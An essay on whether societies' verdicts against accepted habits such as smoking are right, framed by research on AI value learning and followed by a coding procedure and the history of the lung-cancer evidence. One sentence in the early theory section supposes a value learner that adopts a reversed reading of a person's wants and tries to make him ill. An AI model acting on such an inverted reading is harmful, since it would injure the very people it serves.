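# Accepted choices later judged mistakes: smoking, drink-driving and how often such verdicts are right

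## Why a machine that learns human values needs judgments about mistakes

Societies sometimes accept a behaviour for decades and then decide it was a mistake. Smoking and drink-driving are the clearest cases. Both were common and drew little disapproval in the middle of the twentieth century, but by its end most people in rich countries considered smoking a harmful habit and drink-driving a serious offence. Some judgments changed in the opposite direction, and people stopped condemning a behaviour they had once condemned. An *accepted choice* is a behaviour that was common, legal or lightly punished, and not seriously disapproved of at the time. A *verdict* is a widely shared judgment that a common choice is a mistake.

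How often verdicts turn out right matters to artificial intelligence research as well as to historians and doctors. Some researchers hope to build a *value learner*, an AI system that uses what people do and say to try to work out what they want. People make mistakes, so a value learner has to separate the actions that reflect what a person wants from those that are errors. No amount of watching people is enough for this, and verdicts are one of the few things that might provide the missing information.

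### Three readings of a smoker

Suppose a value learner observes a man in 1950 who smokes a packet of cigarettes a day. It models him in two parts. His *reward function* scores each outcome by how much he wants it. His *planner* turns those wants into actions, including any errors he makes along the way.

A man who smokes a packet a day may want to smoke and be acting well on that want. He may want a long and healthy life more than cigarettes but not know the risk, and so plan from a false belief. Or he may want health, know the risk and be unable to stop. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, but they call for different help. A machine that believed he wanted to smoke would fetch his cigarettes. If it thought he didn't know the risk, it would tell him what doctors were finding, and if it thought he couldn't stop, it would help him quit.

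A machine that just copies people doesn't have to judge which of their choices are mistakes, because it only has to predict what they will do. But many of the uses people have in mind for AI require better decisions than human experts make. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, points out that more accurate prediction doesn't help with this, because even a perfect model of a person only lets the machine mimic that person perfectly. To make better choices for a smoker than he makes himself, the machine has to know which parts of his behaviour to disregard.

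### Any want fits any behaviour

The obvious remedy is to gather more evidence, for example by telling the man about the risk and seeing whether he gives up, or by offering to lock his cigarettes away and seeing whether he accepts. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) suppose that the learner already has the man's whole *policy*, meaning what he would do in every situation he could meet, so further observation would add no information.

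A planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. If the man's policy is π, a pair (p, R) fits him when p(R) = π. The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is some planner p with p(R) = π. The proof is to choose the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. If π is smoking a packet a day, that planner returns π whether R rewards smoking, penalises it or rewards stamp collecting.

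Preferring simple explanations, as scientists do elsewhere, doesn't rule out these pairs, even though nobody thinks real people have planners like that. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Once a program can generate π, it needs only a few more symbols to describe a person who wants nothing and merely goes through the motions, or one who wants, at each moment, exactly what he does at that moment. In a short talk on the result, Armstrong listed full rationality among the simplest explanations of human behaviour. On that account, every decision anyone has ever made was the best one open to them, so no smoker has ever made a mistake by smoking.

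Reversing both the planner and the reward function also gives a pair that fits the same behaviour. Let –p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite, so that (–p)(R) = p(–R). Then (–p)(–R) = p(R) = π, because the two minus signs cancel. Suppose the sensible account of the smoker is that he wants health and pleasure and pursues them with ordinary competence and a few blind spots. On the reversed account, he wants illness and misery but is so bad at getting them that he ends up fed, housed and mostly well. Both accounts fit everything he does equally well, but a value learner that believed the reversed one would try to make him ill.

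Armstrong and Mindermann can show that, given a reasonable programming language, the silly pairs lie close to the minimum length. They only conjecture that the sensible pair lies well above it. They argue that such a pair would have to contain a mass of detail about human bias, and that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a short description of it. The sensible pair could conceivably be the shortest way to produce human behaviour. Even then, the reversed pair would remain, since it is about as short as whatever pair it reverses.

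Armstrong and Mindermann use a result on corrupted reward signals to show that if a machine assumes nothing about how a person's values lead to their choices, then in principle even acting cautiously can't rule out a large loss. Whatever the machine does, the person might have a reward function under which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Economists face a milder form of this problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods that economics and machine learning use to infer preferences from choices over time. Both fields generally assume that people choose rationally. Even then, an observer cannot recover a person's rewards, beliefs and discounting of the future all together without further restrictions. A common restriction is to assume that people's beliefs match the true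 probabilities. Applied to the smoker of 1950, this would rule out ignorance and imply that he had weighed up lung cancer and thought cigarettes worth it. The data do not determine which restriction to impose, and the analyst can make an assumption about rewards instead. Rawat and Rust describe work on professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game, and could then estimate what they believed about their own serves.

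### Shared verdicts as a way out

The learner lacks a *normative assumption*, which is an assumption about what people want, or how rational they are, that cannot be inferred from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking for one in people's judgments of each other. People judge each other to be irrational all the time, and they often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people who agree in this way must share assumptions that they did not get from observation, and a value learner could use the same assumptions.

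Armstrong's favourite example is anchoring, in which people who have just heard a high number, even a random one, offer more for a product than people who have just heard a low one. Nearly everyone calls this an error, and almost nobody thinks shoppers secretly value paying prices close to random numbers. In a follow-up post, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, he imagines a seller who compliments some customers and insults others, with the complimented customers paying more. He then imagines the same exchange broadcast to the world. He would call the effect of the random number a bias and the effect of the public insult perfectly rational, with the private insult somewhere between. Something other than the product changes the price in all three cases, so telling bias from rational behaviour here takes a judgment about what ought to matter to a buyer.

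If nearly everyone agrees that a man who smokes a packet a day is making a mistake, the learner can count that agreement against the reading on which he wants to smoke and acts well. An earlier post in the same series, *Normative assumptions: regret*, describes this step as a change in the starting probabilities of the competing pairs. No observation can show that the change is correct, because the pairs it separates predict the same behaviour. The post acknowledges that the assumption therefore becomes part of the definition of what the person wants.

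The post considers a simple rule, which is to treat expressions of regret as true reports of what people want. This helps with the smoker who says he wishes he had never started. It works less well with someone thanking a formal relative for an unwelcome present, and a rule for when to believe people soon becomes as complicated as the original problem.

### Inferring wants and errors together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) begin *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* with someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. They note that a model could predict this person well and still miss what he values. Their program infers a person's preferences jointly with two kinds of error, false beliefs and inconsistency over time. A smoker might not know that smoking is harmful, or might want to quit but be unable to.

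The program models inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how steeply the person discounts. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30 he changes his mind. Agents are called "sophisticated" if they foresee this change and "naive" if they don't. The program starts with a wide range of possible agents, each with its own preferences, beliefs, discount rate and amount of random noise, and uses Bayes' rule to infer which of them best explain the observed actions.

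The test case was a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut store. One character sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut store and goes in. Another takes a longer route that avoids the doughnuts. Evans and colleagues ran three experiments to compare the program's readings with those of human judges:

- They gave 120 people evidence that the character liked the café best and asked them to rate explanations. People gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for the short route, and to avoiding temptation for the long one.
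- They withheld that evidence from two further groups, of 31 and 40 people, who wrote their own explanations. People and program agreed on the three leading types of explanation, and both favoured false beliefs and plain preferences over temptation.
- They showed 50 people a character who chose doughnuts twice and the café once. Of the judges, 54 per cent inferred that the character preferred the café; the program put the probability at 59 per cent.

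The last result is weaker than it looks, because the human figure had a seven-point margin of error, which includes an even split. Still, a method that counted choices would have inferred a preference for doughnuts, and about half of the judges did not. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) extended the approach to people who mistake their goal, plan badly or fumble an action, and again compared the results with those of human judges.

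The program avoids the theorem's result by considering only agents who more or less try to get what they value and who go wrong in a few listed ways. That list is a normative assumption. Even a good list may not fully determine what a person values, as *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows for people who discount hyperbolically. In its example, a gym membership costs 1, exercise costs 16 and the later benefit is worth 30. With k = 1, the plan to join and exercise is worth –1 – 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so the person joins. Exercise is then worth –16 + 30/2 = –1, so he goes home without exercising. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly all settings, even unlimited data on such a person's behaviour would leave his reward function too uncertain to work out what he would do if he discounted consistently.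 Someone trying to help a smoker who cannot stop would need to know something very close to that.

Evans and colleagues themselves ask for alternatives to using human judges as the standard. Another difficulty is that judges bring the opinions of their time. In 1950, before the evidence against cigarettes was widely known, a panel asked why a man smoked a packet a day would probably have answered that he liked smoking. A program tuned to agree with that panel would have scored well but been wrong about many of the smokers it observed.

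### Verdicts change

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that such judgments are unstable. They cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of questions can alter what people report about their own values. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further and treats standards of rationality as social norms that people learn from those around them. If that is right, a verdict may change because the norms have changed, even if no one has learned anything new about the behaviour.

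A learner that only follows current opinion cannot tell whether a change in opinion corrects a mistake or is arbitrary. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that models of value built on preferences alone have trouble distinguishing genuine progress from arbitrary change. Wide agreement is not enough to show that a change is progress. In *How wise is the crowd*, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier find that people who agree tend to be more accurate when they have reached their estimates independently and without bias. Public opinion about a habit rarely meets those conditions, since people take their views from doctors, advertisers and one another.

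Before relying on verdicts, it would help to know how often they are right, meaning what share of the common choices that people came to call mistakes really were mistakes. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of all accepted choices that are mistakes, whether or not anyone has noticed. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 accepted choices are really mistakes, and verdicts form against 50 of them.

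| | Really a mistake | Not a mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict against it | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No verdict | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 accepted choices are mistakes, and people have condemned 50 of the 1,000, 40 of them correctly. Then 80 per cent of the verdicts are right. The 10 verdicts against harmless choices are *false alarms*, and the 60 harmful choices that nobody has condemned are *missed mistakes*. A choice with no verdict against it has about a 6 per cent chance of being a mistake. If 300 of the choices were mistakes and the share of correct verdicts stayed the same, there would be 260 missed mistakes, and that chance would rise to 27 per cent.

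A machine that encounters a smoker today can draw on the existing judgment that smoking is a mistake, so it needs to know how often such judgments are right. In 1950 it would have had no such judgment to draw on. It would have needed to know how often accepted choices are later judged mistakes, to help it decide how far to trust a habit that nobody objects to.

Neither rate can be estimated from famous examples. Smoking and drink-driving are famous because the charge against them proved correct, so a list of such cases makes every verdict look right, just as a list of discredited scares and abandoned prohibitions makes every verdict look wrong, whatever the true rate. Both lists also leave out the largest group in the table, the ordinary habits that nobody condemned and that did no harm, and without that group we can't work out what share of accepted choices are mistakes. Anyone estimating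 either rate has to choose cases by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out.

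## How to tell whether a verdict of "mistake" was right

Once a rule has picked the cases, someone still has to decide which verdicts were right, using the same standard whether or not they like the verdict. The following procedure applies to any case.

1. Show that people accepted the choice at the time, using surveys, laws and professional advice.
2. Ask whether anyone has shown harm with evidence that doesn't depend on disapproval.
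3. Name the people harmed. If the choosers harmed themselves, apply the *own-standards test*, which asks whether the choice was a mistake by the chooser's own aims, given full information and self-control. If others bore the harm, ask whether the choice damaged their interests.
4. Check the verdict against the best rival explanation of the same evidence.
5. See whether the harm fell when people changed their behaviour.

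### Pinning down the choice and the charge

Step 1 is to check whether the choice meets the definition of an accepted choice. Sales figures and surveys can show that the behaviour was common, statutes and court sentences can show that it was legal or lightly punished, and opinion polls and medical textbooks can show that few people seriously disapproved. These documents should date from the period, because people who have since changed their minds may misremember what they used to think. Acceptance can also vary between groups, so each case should be limited to a particular place, population and span of years. If the choice was never accepted, the case is not counted.

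Before looking at the evidence, the coder should write down the charge in the words the verdict's supporters used when it became widely shared. Opponents of cigarettes have called them a cause of lung cancer and also a filthy habit, and no measurement can test the second charge. A coder who chooses the wording after seeing the evidence can rescue a failed verdict by substituting a milder charge that happens to be true.

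### Evidence of harm

Counts of deaths, injuries and illnesses are good evidence for step 2 because they can contradict the verdict however many people hold it. The opinions of professionals are weaker evidence because professionals may share the general disapproval. Disapproval can also be built into definitions. If doctors define a disorder so that the behaviour is itself a symptom, everyone who behaves that way is ill by definition, and no observation could show otherwise. Disapproval can also cause harm itself. A man who loses his job because employers dislike his habit is harmed by their reaction rather than by the habit.

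Even when people who share a habit do suffer more than others, something other than the habit may be the cause. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had been thinking about smoking and lung cancer for over fifteen years, set out nine "viewpoints" for judging whether an association is causal. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) compared them with newer methods and found some of the viewpoints much more useful than others.

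1. *Strength.* Smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, but of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate. Hill thought it much easier to imagine diet or lack of exercise explaining the smaller ratio. A strong association can still have a hidden common cause, though, and a weak one can be causal.
2. *Consistency.* Agreement between studies of different kinds makes a shared error less likely. Repeating one flawed design only repeats the flaw. Hill's example is a study asking ulcer patients and hernia patients about recent domestic crises. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he can put off a hernia operation, so the ulcer patients will always seem to have had more crises.
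3. *Specificity.* A link between one exposure and one disease is telling but rare. Milk once spread scarlet fever, diphtheria and typhoid, among other diseases. Shimonovich and colleagues prefer to look at an outcome that the exposure could not cause. If drinkers have more tuberculosis and also more head lice, overcrowded housing may explain both.
4. *Temporality.* The cause must come before the effect. In a slow disease, early symptoms may have changed the person's habits before anyone made a diagnosis.
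5. *Gradient.* Disease that rises with the dose suggests a cause. But if heavier drinkers also live in more crowded homes, tuberculosis will rise with drinking even if alcohol does nothing.
6. *Plausibility.* A known mechanism helps, but it depends on the biology of the day. A nineteenth-century essayist thought it ridiculous to blame typhus on the vermin aboard an emigrant ship, though lice do carry it.
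7. *Coherence.* The causal claim should not conflict with what is known about the disease. Shimonovich and colleagues found this hard to separate from plausibility and of doubtful use.
8. *Experiment.* If people remove the supposed cause and the disease declines, the case may be at its strongest.
9. *Analogy.* After thalidomide, doctors would accept slighter evidence against another drug in pregnancy. Shimonovich and colleagues found little support for this viewpoint either, and a false alarm can resemble an earlier true one.

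Hill held that none of his nine viewpoints could prove or disprove causation, and he did not intend them as a scoring system. He also considered none of them indispensable, although later writers generally treat temporality (the cause must come before the effect) as essential.

A coder who has to compare many cases needs a more uniform method and can use GRADE, the system medical reviewers use to rate bodies of evidence. It rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and other studies at low. A large effect, such as a risk two to five times as great, raises the rating by one level, and a very large effect raises it by two. A dose-response gradient can also raise it, though Shimonovich and colleagues think gradients may deserve less weight than they usually get. Bias, unexplained disagreement between studies and imprecise estimates lower the rating.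 Researchers cannot randomly assign people to decades of smoking, and the same problem means the evidence on most habits starts at low.

The ratings apply to the claim of harm, not to the decision to act on it. Hill would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, because little would be lost if the suspicion proved wrong. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes, fats or sugar that they liked. A precaution can therefore be sensible even if the warning behind it turns out to be wrong, though the warning still counts as a false alarm in a tally of verdicts.

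### From harmful to mistaken

A harmful choice is not always a mistake. A mountaineer who knows how many climbers die on a peak, and goes up because the climb matters more to her than the risk, may have made no error. Step 2 can establish the danger, but calling her choice a mistake also requires a standard for judging it. In the own-standards test, that standard is her own.

The test draws on theories in which a person's good depends on what they would want if they knew enough. Actual desires are a poor guide because they can rest on false beliefs. A LessWrong post co-written by the user crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. Adding up satisfied desires is also a poor guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes Derek Parfit's case of a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire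 for itself every morning. Someone who took it would satisfy thousands of extra desires and gain nothing. If every satisfied desire counted as a benefit, each craving a smoker satisfied would count in favour of smoking.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed testing desires by exposing them to logic and vivid awareness of the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. The desires that survive are rational. Peter Railton's version, part of the theory he defends in *Moral Realism* (1986), recognises that informed and uninformed people need different things. Someone who already knows when a film starts has no wish to look up the time, but someone who doesn't know perhaps should. Railton therefore asks what a fully informed and rational version of a person would want the actual person to want. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis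 of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) recounts his example of Lonnie, who feels ill and would be better off with clear liquids than with milk. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids, and for Railton that makes them good for him.

The main objection is that full information might turn the chooser into a different person. The philosopher David Sobel argues that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can leave a person unable to judge another fairly. The informed self might have to live each life in turn, forgetting each before starting the next, and then recover all the memories at once. That might drive him mad, or give him an outlook unlike that of anyone who had lived just one of those lives. He might even decide that his ordinary self, being so limited, would be better off dead. It is therefore unclear why the ordinary self should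 take his advice.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies by distinguishing ideal preferences, which require complete information and unlimited powers of thought, from informed ones, which require accurate information and considered judgment about the options at hand. He accepts that the objection damages theories based on ideal preferences but argues that it does not defeat those based on informed ones. This seems right for smoking. A smoker in 1950 lacked a few facts about his risk of disease, and learning them would not have made him a different person. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a harder case, an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he cannot picture life as a cook or a gardener. He might need years outside to make an informed choice, and by then he would no longer be the same person who faced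 it. The own-standards test is therefore more reliable for verdicts that depend on a few facts than for those that condemn a whole way of life.

The own-standards test also relies on a disputed philosophical position. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. By this test, she is making no mistake. Philosophers who think that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whatever they want could say that she is wasting her life. The procedure uses the own-standards test because a coder who overrules informed choosers is likely to follow current opinion.

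### False belief, weak will and disregard of others

Some people choose badly because they have the facts wrong. The economist Douglas Bernheim, whose work Fumagalli discusses, calls a choice a demonstrable mistake if it rests on a view of the options that conflicts with the information available to the chooser, and if the chooser would have chosen differently without that misunderstanding. By this strict test, a smoker in 1930 might not have made a demonstrable mistake, since little of the information available to him contradicted his belief that cigarettes were safe. The own-standards test takes into account the facts he lacked, so we can use it to call his choice a mistake without implying that he should have known better.

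A weak-willed person knows the facts but acts against his own settled preference. It is hard to tell which preference is settled. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on Brandt's theory, describes a 20-year-old who knows that at 60 he will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but finds 60 too far off to worry about. At 60 he may wish he had never started smoking. That doesn't show that he was weak-willed at 20, because he may have cared less about his later years then. Sobel raises the same difficulty about the fully informed self, whose advice might change with age and so contradict itself.

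When someone's choices change with the circumstances, Bernheim would say it is indeterminate which option is better for them, unless one of the choices is demonstrably a mistake. Critics such as Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman go further and argue that economists often cannot tell which of a person's conflicting preferences is the informed one. Fumagalli answers that several kinds of evidence together can usually narrow the possibilities. For smokers, this evidence includes attempts to quit and surveys of regret. An attempt to quit is the stronger sign of weak will because it shows that the smoker's preferences conflicted at the time of the choice.

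A person can also act on accurate beliefs and with perfect self-control while ignoring the harm to everyone else. Railton discusses David Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats and steals whenever it suits him. The knave agrees that this is unjust but doesn't care, so he passes the own-standards test. When others bear the harm, the coder therefore checks in step 3 whether the people affected would have agreed to bear it if they had known the facts. A drunk driver who knows the danger and doesn't care fails only this check. One who wrongly believes that he drives well after six pints is also mistaken about the facts, and a coder can record both failures.

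Judging a choice to be a mistake does not settle what anyone may do about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so someone can believe both that smokers are harming themselves and that nobody has the right to stop them.

### Rival explanations and changes in behaviour

Hill thought his viewpoints should help to answer whether anything else explains the facts equally well or better, and Step 4 comes from that question. A rival explanation has to be specific. Hill had no patience with armchair critics who say only that some hidden factor might exist. The statistician Ronald Fisher's suggestion that the same genes might incline people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer met this standard because other researchers could test it.

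Findings of no harm need the same scrutiny. Hill complained that researchers far too often read "no significant difference" as "no difference". A small study that finds no harm may have been too small to detect it, so it cannot overturn a verdict. Regret may not show that a habit was a mistake either, since people may say they regret it because others have begun to frown on it.

For step 5, Hill asks of any preventive measure, "Does it in fact prevent?" His examples are cutting the dust in a workshop, changing lubricating oils and giving up cigarettes. The nickel refineries of South Wales, which he describes elsewhere in the paper, also bear on this question. Among about a thousand workers and pensioners, 16 died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, compared with one expected from national rates, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with an expected fraction of one. Some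 of the refining processes had changed in 1923, long before anyone recognised a special hazard. Among men who started work after that year, Hill reported no nasal cancer and no excess of lung cancer, although nobody had yet identified the substance responsible.

This is unusually good evidence because the change came before the alarm, so changing opinions about the work could not have caused the fall. The comparison is somewhat weaker because the later recruits had less time to develop a slow disease. Most cases are harder to judge, because people who give up a condemned habit may also take up healthy ones, and treatment may improve over the same years. A coder should look for a comparison group that did not change and allow enough time for the disease to appear.

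### The circularity problem

Checking whether a verdict was right requires a standard other than current opinion. If "right" meant only "what we now think", every verdict people still hold would be right and every one they have dropped would be wrong, so counting right and wrong verdicts would show only which opinions had survived. Someone doing the same count in 1950 would have found that all the verdicts held then were right.

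Steps 2 and 5 limit the problem because they can produce answers that nobody wants. They resemble two conditions that, as Zhuang explains, Railton sets for a realist account of value. *Independence* requires that the facts about what is good for people not depend on opinions about it. Evidence of harm that ignores disapproval serves this purpose. *Feedback* requires that people be able to interact with those facts and learn from the results, as Lonnie might if he happened to drink clear liquids, felt better and came to want them. Watching what happens when behaviour changes provides this kind of feedback.

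Some circularity remains, because a coder must still decide what counts as harm. Nearly everyone counts an early death, but people disagree about lost dignity or a wasted talent. Scientists may also search harder for harm in habits that people already dislike, and enough searching will turn up some associations by chance.

Zhuang finds a related difficulty in Railton's own theory. David is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his flat. The question is whether an informed David would want him to go. If an outsider can answer only by already knowing that music is good for David, the account is circular. If the answer is based on David's present tastes, his good depends on his state of mind after all. If it is based on the tastes he would have if fully informed, the real David, who perhaps feels nothing for music, may have no reason to go. The smoker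 is an easier case because most people already want to be healthy, and the dispute is about whether cigarettes damage their health. There is no such agreed aim when the verdict is that a way of life is empty or unnatural.

Railton thinks current moralities could be wrong "in quite general ways". If they are, coders who share them will make the same errors, so agreement between coders will not reveal those errors.

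### A coding sheet

Two people should fill in the sheet separately and report how often they disagreed, because every step requires judgment. *GLP-1 and dual GIP/GLP-1 receptor agonists' psychopharmacology and putative neuropsychiatric associated effects*, a recent drug-safety review that uses Hill's viewpoints, acknowledges that such evaluations are arguably "narrative and interpretative".

| Item | What the coder records |
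|---|---|
| Case | Place, population and period; the charge in its original wording |
| 1. Accepted? | Evidence from surveys, law and professional advice; yes or no |
| 2. Harm shown? | What researchers measured, the size of the effect and its GRADE certainty |
| 3. Whose interests? | Choosers, others or both; false belief, weak will, disregard of others, or no mistake |
| 4. Best rival explanation | The rival in one sentence; refuted, still open, or better than the verdict |
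| 5. Did harm fall? | Yes, no, or no usable comparison |
| Outcome | One of the four below, with the date of the latest evidence |

- *Vindicated*: the evidence shows the harm charged with moderate or high certainty, the choice fails the test in step 3, the best rival is refuted, and harm fell when behaviour changed. Where step 5 offers no usable comparison, the certainty in step 2 must be high.
- *Overturned*: studies able to detect the harm found none worth worrying about, a rival explains the evidence better, or the charge turns out to have rested on disapproval alone.
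- *Partly right*: part of the charge holds and part fails. The harm may affect only heavy users, for example, or it may be real but something that most choosers knowingly accept.
- *Unsettled*: the evidence does not support any of the other three outcomes. A verdict that nobody has properly tested belongs here, however obvious it seems.

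## Smoking: how the harm was established

In 1950 smoking fully met the definition of an accepted choice. Kinlen (2005), in *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*, puts the share of British men who smoked that year at 80 per cent. Even among the British male doctors surveyed in 1951, only 17 per cent were lifelong non-smokers (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004, *Mortality in relation to smoking*).

Many American doctors smoked too, and cigarette companies used them to reassure customers. From 1946 the makers of Camel claimed in advertisements that more doctors smoked Camels than any other cigarette, and medical journals also carried tobacco advertisements. According to *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians*, doctors began to disappear from cigarette advertising only in the mid-1950s, when the industry's strategists decided that they were no longer credible in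 that role. In a 1958 Gallup poll, 44 per cent of Americans said that smoking caused cancer, and the figure rose to 78 per cent by 1968.

### Earlier campaigns against tobacco

People condemned tobacco long before anyone could measure its effects on health. In 1604 James I of England published *A Counterblaste to Tobacco*, which called smoking loathsome to the eye, hateful to the nose, harmful to the brain and dangerous to the lungs. He disliked the smell, the expense and the idea of copying Native Americans, and his argument about the brain relied on hot, cold, wet and dry humours. His only physical evidence was a report that autopsies of some heavy smokers had found an oily soot inside their bodies. He also raised the import duty on tobacco about fortyfold.

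American reformers in the 1890s campaigned against cigarettes in particular, saying that they stunted boys' growth, weakened their minds and led them to drink and crime. North Dakota, Iowa and Tennessee banned cigarette sales before 1900, and around a dozen states did so at some point. By 1927 they had all repealed their bans on sales to adults.

Many doctors thought the campaign was nonsense. *The Truth About Cigarettes*, an 1898 editorial in a medical journal, reported that eminent physicians almost unanimously saw little truth in the outcry, except where the young were concerned, and called the popular belief a "sanctified fraud". It argued that a cigarette should do the least harm because it gives the smallest dose of tobacco. These doctors had little evidence to go on, because lung cancer was rare and few of their patients could have smoked cigarettes for decades.

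The reformers' verdict is coded as partly right. Cigarettes did damage health, but nobody has shown that they turned boys into criminals. Even on health, the reformers had no evidence that could have tested their claim. The coding can also depend on when it is done. Someone assessing the case in 1930 would have seen a moral panic that had spread, led to laws and collapsed, and would probably have recorded the verdict as overturned.

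### The hospital studies of 1950

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some experts attributed the rise to better diagnosis, but it had been as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best hospitals. Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, therefore looked for a cause in the environment. Thun (2005), in *When truth is unwelcome*, notes that both men smoked and at first expected the cause to be tarred roads and car exhausts.

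The researchers used a case-control study, which compares people who have a disease with similar people who don't. Twenty London hospitals told them about cancer patients, and four hospital social workers interviewed the patients using a fixed list of questions. For each lung cancer patient, the social workers also interviewed a patient of the same sex and about the same age who didn't have cancer, usually in the same hospital. Anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year counted as a smoker.

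Two of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, against 27 of the 649 men in the comparison group. The odds of being a smoker were therefore 647 to 2 among the cancer patients and 622 to 27 in the comparison group, which gives an odds ratio of about 14. For a rare disease the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, so smokers were getting lung cancer at about 14 times the rate of non-smokers. The estimate is imprecise because only 2 of the cancer patients were non-smokers, but chance would produce so large a gap between the groups less than once in a million times. Heavy smoking was also more common among the smokers with lung cancer, 26 per cent of whom smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, against 13.5 per cent of the smokers in the comparison group.

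The interviewers nearly always knew who had lung cancer and might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill could check for this bias because the interviewers had also questioned 209 patients who were thought to have lung cancer but turned out not to have it. These patients reported smoking about as much as the other patients without the disease, and much less than those who had it, so the interviewers' expectations could not have produced the result. Patients with other chest diseases also reported ordinary smoking habits, which counts against the idea that people with a bad cough exaggerated how much they smoked.

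The study probably underestimated the risk because its comparison group included patients with heart and chest diseases that researchers later traced to smoking. That group may therefore have contained more smokers than a healthy group would have.

Thun counts five case-control studies on smoking and lung cancer from 1950. The largest American one was by Ernest Wynder, a medical student with no training in statistics, and Evarts Graham, a famous chest surgeon. According to Doll and Hill's summary, only 1.3 per cent of 605 men with the main types of lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14.6 per cent of other hospital patients of the same ages. Of the men with cancer, 51.2 per cent smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 19.1 per cent of the other patients. Graham, a heavy smoker, had doubted that the study was needed. He gave up cigarettes in 1951 and died of lung cancer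 in 1957.

### Following smokers forward

A case-control study depends on what sick people remember and on who is in the comparison group. A cohort study avoids both problems by recording people's habits first and then tracking who dies. Three large cohort studies had reported results by the time US Surgeon General Leroy Burney reviewed the evidence in *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959). His review gives early results from Doll and Hill's study of 40,701 British doctors. Over four and a half years, the yearly death rate from lung cancer among men aged 35 and over was 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers.

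Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society followed 187,783 white men aged 50 to 69. After 44 months, the death rate from lung cancer was 12.8 per 100,000 among men who had never smoked and about ten times as high, at 127.2, among men who had smoked only cigarettes. When they counted only the cases with the firmest diagnoses, the rate among men who smoked two or more packets a day was 64 times the rate among men who had never smoked, although the lower rate was based on only 4 deaths. Harold Dorn of the National Cancer Institute also found a tenfold difference among 249,000 holders of government life insurance.

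Hammond and Horn also compared men who still smoked with men who had stopped. Among those who smoked, or had smoked, less than a packet a day, the rate of securely diagnosed lung cancer was 57.6 for current smokers and 8.3 for men who had given up at least ten years earlier, compared with 3.4 for men who had never smoked.

On the GRADE scale, a tenfold risk is large enough to raise observational evidence from low certainty to high, but only if nothing else explains the difference.

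### Fisher's objection

In 1957 Britain's Medical Research Council concluded that the most reasonable interpretation of the evidence was that smoking directly caused lung cancer. Ronald Fisher, one of the main founders of modern statistics, thought this premature. In *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959), a pamphlet of his letters and lectures, he accepted that smokers got more lung cancer but argued that the association could have other explanations. The early stages of the cancer might irritate the lungs and make people want to smoke, or the same genes might cause both the habit and the disease.

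Fisher had some evidence for the genetic explanation. Strains of mice differ in the cancers they get, and people with blood group A get more stomach cancer. To find out whether genes also affect smoking, he compared identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half. Among German men, 12 of 51 identical pairs had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 fraternal pairs. A critic replied that identical twins copy each other. Fisher then obtained data on British twins, mostly women, some of whom had grown up apart. Copying did not seem to explain the likeness, since 23 of the 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth had similar habits, as did 21 of the 26 pairs who had stayed together.

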